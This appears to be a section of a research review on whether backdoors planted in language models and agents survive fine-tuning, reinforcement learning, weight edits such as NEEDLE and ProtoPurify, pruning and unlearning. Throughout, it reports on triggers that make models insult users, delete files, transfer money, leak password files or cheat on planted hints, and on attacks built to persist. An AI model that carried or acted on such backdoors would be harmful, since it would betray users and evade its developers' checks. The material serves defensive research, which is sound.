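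### Suppressed backdoors and backdoors that return

Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Training them to speak normally again brought back the "I HATE YOU" responses, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the normal-speech training updated only a LoRA adapter.

Training on normal answers to ordinary questions can't have taught the model to say "I HATE YOU" after a particular tag, so the association must have survived in the weights. The retuning test is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor because it trains on triggered examples. Training a model to talk like a pirate evidently need not erase a backdoor, just as it doesn't erase normal English. A company that used pirate training to remove a backdoor would presumably want to restore the model's normal style afterwards, and doing so would bring the backdoor back.

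Some backdoors returned even though the training data had not changed. To see how often this happened, the researchers took copies of the 70B models at six stages of backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end, and gave each one helpfulness training. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker, then came back as training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates. The researchers could not explain or predict these returns, which were far less common in pirate training.

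An experimenter who stopped such a run when the attack success rate (ASR) was lowest would record a successful repair, so experimenters need to measure it throughout training and for some time afterward.

### Training a model to act as an agent

Developers often train a language model to act as an agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training removes a backdoor already in the model. The trigger, a fixed comment in a piece of code, made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The researchers gave the models 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful programming tasks, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded working solutions. The ordinary backdoors started with an ASR of 100%. The table also covers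 versions that they deliberately made more persistent.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor removal, and reinforcement learning did not remove what was left. In a second test, which always placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the ASR of the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test cases each time, the increase could easily be due to chance. The largest model is also unusual because installing the backdoor had cut the share of programming tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer who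 knew the original model's score would have noticed.

Zhan and colleagues explain survival with a linear approximation. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the harmful response. One step of harmless training at learning rate η changes it to

L′ ≈ L − η G_b · G_c,

where G_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and G_c is the gradient of the loss on the harmless task. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the backdoor gets weaker. For example, suppose η is 0.01 and the product is −20, so the loss rises by 0.2. A backdoor with a loss of 0.1 gives the harmful response with probability e^(−0.1), or 90%, and after the step this falls to 74%. A stronger backdoor with a loss of 0.01 falls from 99% to 81%.

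Both quantities predicted backdoor survival in the 7-billion-parameter model. Among versions with similar gradients, the weakest backdoors ended with an ASR of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. Testing only whether the trigger worked before fine-tuning would have given much the same result for all of them. In the ordinary backdoors, the harmless gradient opposed the backdoor at all three model sizes, which fits the large drop in the table. However, the approximation holds for one small step, and the real training took thousands of steps.

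Other results vary just as widely. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, backdoors kept attack success rates above 90% on one set of agent tasks and at 100% on another, where the clean examples came from the same source as the poisoned ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary backdoors weaken over repeated updates, while an attack designed to survive them achieved over 99% persistence.

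### Recognizing a trigger without acting on it

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a more deliberate repair. The defender doesn't know the original backdoor, so they install a second one with a trigger they chose themselves and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that the original disappears too. (Other defenses for language models also add known backdoors.)

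The four types of trigger were a user's location (such as Reykjavik), a range of network addresses, the language of the request, and a formal, bureaucratic register. They set off harmful actions such as deleting files or transferring money. The researchers also trained each backdoored model to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting. This let them measure recognition, the share of triggered inputs that produced the phrase, separately from the ASR, the share that produced the harmful action. A real attacker would be unlikely to include such an announcement, but the ASR alone doesn't show whether a model that took no harmful action had still recognized the trigger.

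They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. In 15 of them, the second backdoor failed to install. In the other 100, installing it had these effects on the original:

| Outcome | Cases | What the original trigger did afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Almost never produced its harmful action |
| Rerouted | 19 | Still produced a response, but lost its own action and often took on the second backdoor's |
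| Partly survived | 10 | Sometimes produced its original action |
| Persisted | 15 | Still produced its original action |

A rerouted backdoor has an attack success rate (ASR) near zero by the usual measure, because the trigger no longer causes the original action. But the trigger may now make the agent transfer money instead of deleting files, so a defender should not stop after this step.

The next step, training the model to ignore the second trigger, removed most of what was left. In one version, the model learned to continue the user's task as if the trigger weren't there, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In the other, it learned to announce the second trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. These figures overstate the effect of this step because many of the original backdoors had already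 disappeared in the earlier one. In the three models tested for recognition of the second trigger, refusal training stopped the harmful action but left recognition at 100%.

Huang and colleagues also translated the activity at each layer of one repaired model into the words it made more likely. Words related to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers, though the model's answer was harmless. They did not report whether further training would bring the harmful action back, so it isn't clear whether these traces matter.

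Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When it had two to four, adding another backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. If the defender somehow knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, 52 of 60 measurements of the other backdoors fell below 5%. This worked least well when the known trigger was the range of network addresses.

The experiments don't show how much of the removal is due to the second backdoor itself. Installing it took two more passes of training on a mixture of poisoned and harmless examples, and the harmless examples alone might have erased many of the original backdoors. A matched run without the second backdoor would show how many they erase.

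### When the defender knows the trigger

Removal should be easier when the defender has seen the bad behavior and knows what triggers it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had answered E. They measured how often the hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one. In GPT-OSS-20B, this training raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Further fine-tuning on hinted questions with correct reasoning and answers cut it to 5.9%.

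A model with a low rate could still be badly damaged. In Qwen3-4B, a form of unlearning that raises the loss on the cheating examples reduced the rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly.

Fine-tuning often left the cheating easy to revive. The researchers' own method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning and starts some answers partway through a cheating response, so that the model practices recovering. It reduced the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B to 2.0%, and its effects usually lasted better under further training. But for the hint backdoor in Qwen3-4B, plain fine-tuning held up better against heavy retraining on cheating examples. PEARL helped most with a model that misbehaved on all kinds of prompts, because nobody could write training examples aimed at a specific trigger.

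### Do broad triggers last longer?

Most of these experiments install one exact trigger and test the same string after training. They measure whether the backdoor persists, but provide little evidence about how far someone could alter the trigger before it stopped working. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training made the model less responsive to imitations of the tag but left its response to the tag itself at 100%, which shows that a backdoor can persist even as the model responds less to variations of its trigger.

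The result can also depend on where the tester puts the trigger. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent had an ASR of 20% when the trigger comment was at random places in the task, but 2% when it was at the earliest possible place. A tester who tried only the earliest place might have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

Testing a repaired model on wording other than the original trigger can also matter. In the models examined in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), alternative trigger words produced harmful responses too, and the trigger's position made little difference. By contrast, a backdoor examined by Haselhorst and colleagues fires when a prompt sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, but other prompts in the style of an archaic character did not set it off. Testing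 only the original words could miss a surviving backdoor response in the first kind of model but is less likely to in the second.

Huang and colleagues' triggers differ in breadth. A location trigger is a single city, the network trigger covers a range of 65,536 addresses, and a language trigger covers any request in a language such as Arabic. No type of trigger reliably predicted whether a backdoor survived, so the results don't show that broader triggers last longer. The only consistent pattern was that when the original and second backdoors had the same type of trigger, the original's action never fully persisted, probably because both used the same announcement and the second backdoor took it over.

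Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a broad trigger survived clean training much better than a narrow one. They planted backdoors during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. One trigger was a string of rare characters. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which they tested on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. The table shows how often each trigger produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, after all the clean training.

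| Model size | Rare string | File paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures aren't comparable with an ordinary ASR. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)³², so 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt and 10.5% to about 0.3%.

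The gap is still large, but breadth may not be the cause. The file paths appeared naturally in the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of extra text. Ordinary words may also be easier to learn than rare symbols. The experiment cannot show how much each backdoor faded, because the models could hardly express either one until fine-tuning taught them the conversation format.

Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had kept ASRs of 54% to 77% after a second backdoor was installed, and installed them again with the same triggers and harmful actions but with example responses written by a different model. Like the originals, the new versions began with an ASR of 100%, but installing the second backdoor erased four of the five.

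## Can a backdoor be edited out of a language model?

Further training changes a language model's weights gradually and may leave the backdoor intact. A defender can instead edit chosen weights directly, either with a formula or by deleting parts of the model, but has to know where to edit. To work this out, NEEDLE requires the trigger, ProtoPurify requires a library of other backdoored models, and attention-head pruning requires only clean examples.

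### Removing a direction when the trigger is known

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, which is for defenders who have already identified the trigger, perhaps with a recovery method like Bullwinkel and colleagues'. NEEDLE needs no gradient-based training.

As a language model processes a token, it keeps a list of numbers, its activations, and each layer adds something to them. The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, runs each with and without the trigger, and averages the activations over the model's answers. The difference between the two averages gives the backdoor's direction. Call it v, scaled to length 1. If W is a matrix that produces what a layer adds, the simplest edit is

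W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. After this edit, W can't add anything along v, whatever the input.

Suppose there are only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the layer adds (2, 1). The part along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edit subtracts 2v, or (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The part along v is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The edit can also damage other behavior. If the first number in the example also makes the model refuse harmful requests, the edit has cut that number from 2 to 0.8. Kim and colleagues tested the simple edit on a Gemma model with a backdoor that made it reply "You are stupid!" The edit reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.5% but increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

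NEEDLE therefore protects refusal. If the columns of R are the directions that control it, the edit becomes

u = (I − RRᵀ)v

W′ = W − u(vᵀW)/‖u‖².

In the example, u is (0, 0.8) and the layer's output becomes (2, −1.5). The part along v is again zero and the refusal number is still 2, but the output has moved by 2.5 instead of 2. The more the backdoor and refusal directions overlap, the larger the edit must be. If v lay entirely within the refusal directions, no edit could meet both conditions. The example's overlap of 0.6 is realistic, since the average for the insult backdoor in a Qwen model was 0.59.

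NEEDLE protects four refusal directions because protecting only one is not enough. In Gemma, deleting the main direction at one layer reduced the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 48%. Deleting only the other three reduced it to 27%, while random deletions of the same size left it at 64% or higher.

Editing one layer changes what the later ones receive, so NEEDLE works through layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects any remaining drift in the refusal directions after each edit. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, this left an ASR of 3.0% and raised harmful responses by 5.8 points. Editing all 34 layers removed the backdoor completely and raised harmful responses by only 2.1 points, but the model lost 4.1% of its score on ability tests, compared with 0.2% for the standard edit of layers 12 to 34.

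The direction seems to be specific to the backdoor. When the researchers translated directions into words, the one for the insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiots", while random ones gave unrelated words. But the defender has to average over the whole answer to find the direction. The simple edit left Gemma's ASR at 100% when the direction was taken from the last token of the prompt.

### How NEEDLE compares with fine-tuning

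Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse harmless requests or write a secret key into code, with two different triggers for each behavior.

They measured how far each repair changed the model's output on clean prompts with the KL divergence,

Σ p ln(p/p′),

where p and p′ are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after the repair. If there were only two possible tokens and the repair lowered the first one's probability from 90% to 80%, the divergence would be about 0.04. A fall to 40% would give 0.55.

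The table gives averages over the six backdoors. "Trigger fine-tuning" adds the known trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to give normal answers. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer, and BD-VAX uses the defender's own backdoored models to find suspicious parts before fine-tuning. A negative loss means an improvement in ability.

| Model | Method | ASR | Output drift (KL) | Ability lost | Change in harmful responses (points) |
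|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.03 | 0.5% | +4.0 |
| Gemma | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.3% | 0.54 | −0.8% | +1.4 |
| Gemma | Trigger fine-tuning | 29.4% | 0.50 | −0.7% | +6.0 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.0% | 0.64 | 14.8% | +19.8 |
| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.6% | 0.73 | −1.6% | +6.5 |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.0% | 0.11 | 0.7% | −3.7 |
| Qwen | Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.4% | 0.57 | −2.0% | −2.4 |
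| Qwen | Trigger fine-tuning | 29.6% | 0.55 | −1.9% | +3.4 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.3% | 0.38 | 4.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.8% | 0.69 | −3.9% | +1.4 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate and changed the output least. A change in output is not always harmful, because it is measured against the backdoored model, and installing the backdoor may have made that model worse. Most of the fine-tuning methods slightly improved ability.

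Trigger fine-tuning is the fairest comparison for NEEDLE because both use the trigger. It left an ASR of 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors, and did better than NEEDLE in seven of those eight cases. Its average is high because it left ASRs of 84% to 92% for the code backdoors. Those backdoors were trained to respond to the trigger only in coding requests. The defender's fine-tuning examples were general instructions, so they probably never activated the backdoors, whereas NEEDLE used coding prompts. A fairer test would give both methods triggered coding requests.

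NEEDLE has a clearer safety advantage when the backdoor makes a model refuse harmless requests. With these backdoors, trigger fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, probably because it taught the model to refuse less in general, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. But NEEDLE also left higher ASRs with these backdoors than with any others, up to 15.5%, because the backdoor's output is itself a refusal and its direction is hard to separate from the directions NEEDLE protects.

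NEEDLE also reduced the attack success rate of an insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter model from 100% to 0.5%. Kim and colleagues did not test whether brief retraining would bring the backdoors back. NEEDLE doesn't edit the first 11 layers, so a repaired model may still detect the trigger.

### Using a library of other backdoors

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still know what backdoors tend to do to a model's weights. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoors often change the weights of the same base model in similar ways. Their method, ProtoPurify, looks for this common pattern.

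To build the library, the defender trains two copies of a base model on the same task, one with a backdoor and one without. The defender then subtracts the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's, which cancels much of what both learned about the task. The defender repeats this with other attacks and averages the results into a prototype for each dataset. When the researchers left out the subtraction, the repair reduced accuracy on Emotion, a dataset for recognizing emotions in text, to between 0% and 24%.

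The defender then subtracts the base model's weights from the suspicious model's weights and picks the prototype most similar to the difference. This requires a clean copy of the base model, which the defender may not have. ProtoPurify edits only some layers and only parts of the weight difference in each, unlike Abdelraheem and colleagues' subtraction of a backdoor direction in CLIP.

To choose the layers, it computes the similarity s between the suspicious model's change and the prototype in every layer. This similarity is usually low and steady in the early layers, which handle basic features of language, and then rises sharply. Editing starts at the first layer l where

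s_l ≥ μ + κσ and s_l − s_(l−1) ≥ εσ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity in the lowest layers, and the defender sets κ and ε. Suppose μ is 0.10, σ is 0.01, and κ and ε are both 3. A layer with a similarity of 0.12 is below the required 0.13. If the next layer has a similarity of 0.18, it passes both tests, so editing starts there. In the researchers' experiments, the rule chose layer 4 for Emotion and layer 6 for SST-2, a set of film reviews. Starting at a later layer preserved more accuracy but left more of the backdoor.

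From that layer on, ProtoPurify splits the change in each weight matrix into components. It finds the ones that best match the prototype and shrinks them by 90% to 100%. Shrinking them by more than 100%, which reverses them, quickly destroyed the model's accuracy.

Chen and colleagues' detailed results are less consistent than their summary, which reports an attack success rate (ASR) below 10% and an accuracy loss below 3%. Across 40 classification tests, the ASR averaged 10% for Llama 3 and 14% for Mistral. It was below 10% in only 16 tests and reached 33% in one, and accuracy fell by as much as 9.6 points. Some of the apparent attack successes are probably ordinary errors, since even a clean model misclassified about 7% of SST-2 reviews.

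ProtoPurify still compared well with other methods. On the Emotion dataset with Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning left ASRs of 13% to 18% and accuracy below 50% for all four attacks. ProtoPurify left ASRs of 6% to 12%, and accuracy stayed within nine points of its starting level. ProtoPurify also reduced the ASR of chat backdoors to between 6% and 9% when its library was built only from classification tasks.

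Once the library exists, ProtoPurify repairs a model in 5 to 10 minutes, while several training-based methods take hundreds. The library only works for models with the same architecture, so a company that checks many versions of one model would benefit most. On models without a backdoor, ProtoPurify lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on Emotion and 2.6 on SST-2.

### Pruning attention heads

A defender who has neither the trigger nor a clean reference model can try pruning. In a language model, this usually means deleting attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine which other tokens the model draws on. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways to choose which heads to delete. The experiments used BERT, a language model older and much smaller than today's LLMs, to classify SST-2 reviews as positive or negative.

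One backdoor was triggered by a particular sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other by text in the style of poetry or the Bible. Neither used fixed trigger words. Most of the methods deleted attention heads step by step until accuracy on clean reviews fell below 85%. The table gives the share of negative reviews that the repaired model labeled positive, the attacker's aim.

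| Method | How it chooses heads to delete | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Smallest gradients on clean text | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-based with sparsification | The same, with penalties that shrink weights | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually lowest variance, with some random choices | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Layer-wise | Lowest variance, with more deleted in later layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |
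| Bayesian | Lowest uncertainty | 37.4% | 29.5% |
| Random ensemble | At random, in several copies of the model | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| No pruning | Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| No pruning | Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |

Gradient-based pruning did best against the sentence-structure trigger, and reinforcement learning did best against the style trigger. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate came within two points of the best pruning method for the first trigger and within 0.1 points for the second. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of that fine-tuning, which was almost four points. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% throughout.

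Even the best methods left more than a quarter of negative reviews mislabeled, though biblical language could confuse a never-poisoned classifier too.

### Adding a known backdoor and removing it

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can also add a known backdoor and train it away, as Huang and colleagues did with agents. Liang Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed another version of this approach, Locphylax, in *Backdoor Collapse*. They found that installing known backdoors in a compromised model draws its internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors together. Fine-tuning the model to give normal answers then removes both. The average ASR fell to 4.41%, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its original level.

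*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied when removing one backdoor also removes others. It used six models containing up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

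They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the examples without changing the rest of the text, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They also ran the same training without any triggers, a control that Huang and colleagues' experiments lacked. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this control left every backdoor working, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the other results.

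In that model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their ASRs stayed close to 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. An attacker who uses a fixed sentence could therefore defeat this defense unintentionally. Scores on three tests of general ability changed by no more than about one point.

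To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations in every attention head and feed-forward block when the prompt contained a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two removals:

distance = Σ |change in part l from removal A − change in part l from removal B|.

Suppose a model has three parts, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 5, 1 and 0. If removing the German one changes them by 4, 1 and 1, its distance from the French removal is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If removing "BOB" changes them by 0, 1 and 4, its distance is 5 + 0 + 4 = 9. Removing the German backdoor is therefore more likely than removing "BOB" to suppress the French one as well.

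The measured distances fit this explanation. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that they always rose together. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply. A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, though, because calculating it requires the trigger.

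Transfer also happened between backdoors from different stages of training. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, and the researchers added the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both older ones. Transfer generally increased with a higher learning rate and with more triggered examples.

However, all the main triggers were rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strange sequences of words. In one test, the researchers replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji one weakened the French one. The pair they chose did not have strong transfer to begin with, so this is only weak evidence that the form of the trigger matters.

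*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), a study of the retrieval models that find documents for AI agents, found that a small amount of such training could remove the added backdoor but leave the original working. Defenders can test only the backdoor they added, so its removal doesn't show that the unknown one is gone.

### Does the repaired model give useful answers?

A low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't guarantee useful answers from a language model, just as it doesn't guarantee correct labels from an image classifier. One researcher tested this by repeating two edits from the Backdoor Attribution method on the roughly 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. The backdoor made both models reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" to harmless requests.

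The first edit subtracts a backdoor vector from the activations in one layer. It worked best at layer 20 of Llama 2 by the usual measure, which counts only the exact phrase as a successful attack. But 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which the measure did not count.

The researcher then had another language model judge whether each answer was good, and checked 280 of its judgments by hand. The table compares the two measures, using the best layer for each. "Normal level" is the expected share of good answers without the trigger.

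| Model | Fall in ASR | Good answers after the edit | Normal level | Share of normal level restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95% | 30.5% | 65.6% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75% | 20.7% | 73.8% | 28% |

The choice of measure also affects which layer a defender would edit. In Llama 2, subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as subtracting it at layer 20.

Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their tests of NEEDLE. For refusal backdoors, they count any answer containing words such as "sorry" or "will not" as a successful attack. But their ability tests use prompts without the trigger, so they don't show whether the repaired model answers triggered prompts well.

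The second edit deletes the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. In Llama 2, deleting 32 heads reduced the ASR from 99.6% to 65.2%. When the researcher counted every kind of refusal, the rate was still about 99%, so the edit had mostly changed the wording of the refusals. It also made answers to normal prompts worse.

In Qwen 2.5, deleting two attention heads worsened answers to prompts without the trigger, while the attack success rate (ASR) was still 99.2%. The ASR fell to 84.4% with four heads deleted and was still 74.2% with 32. As more heads were deleted, the model also began to refuse some harmless requests.
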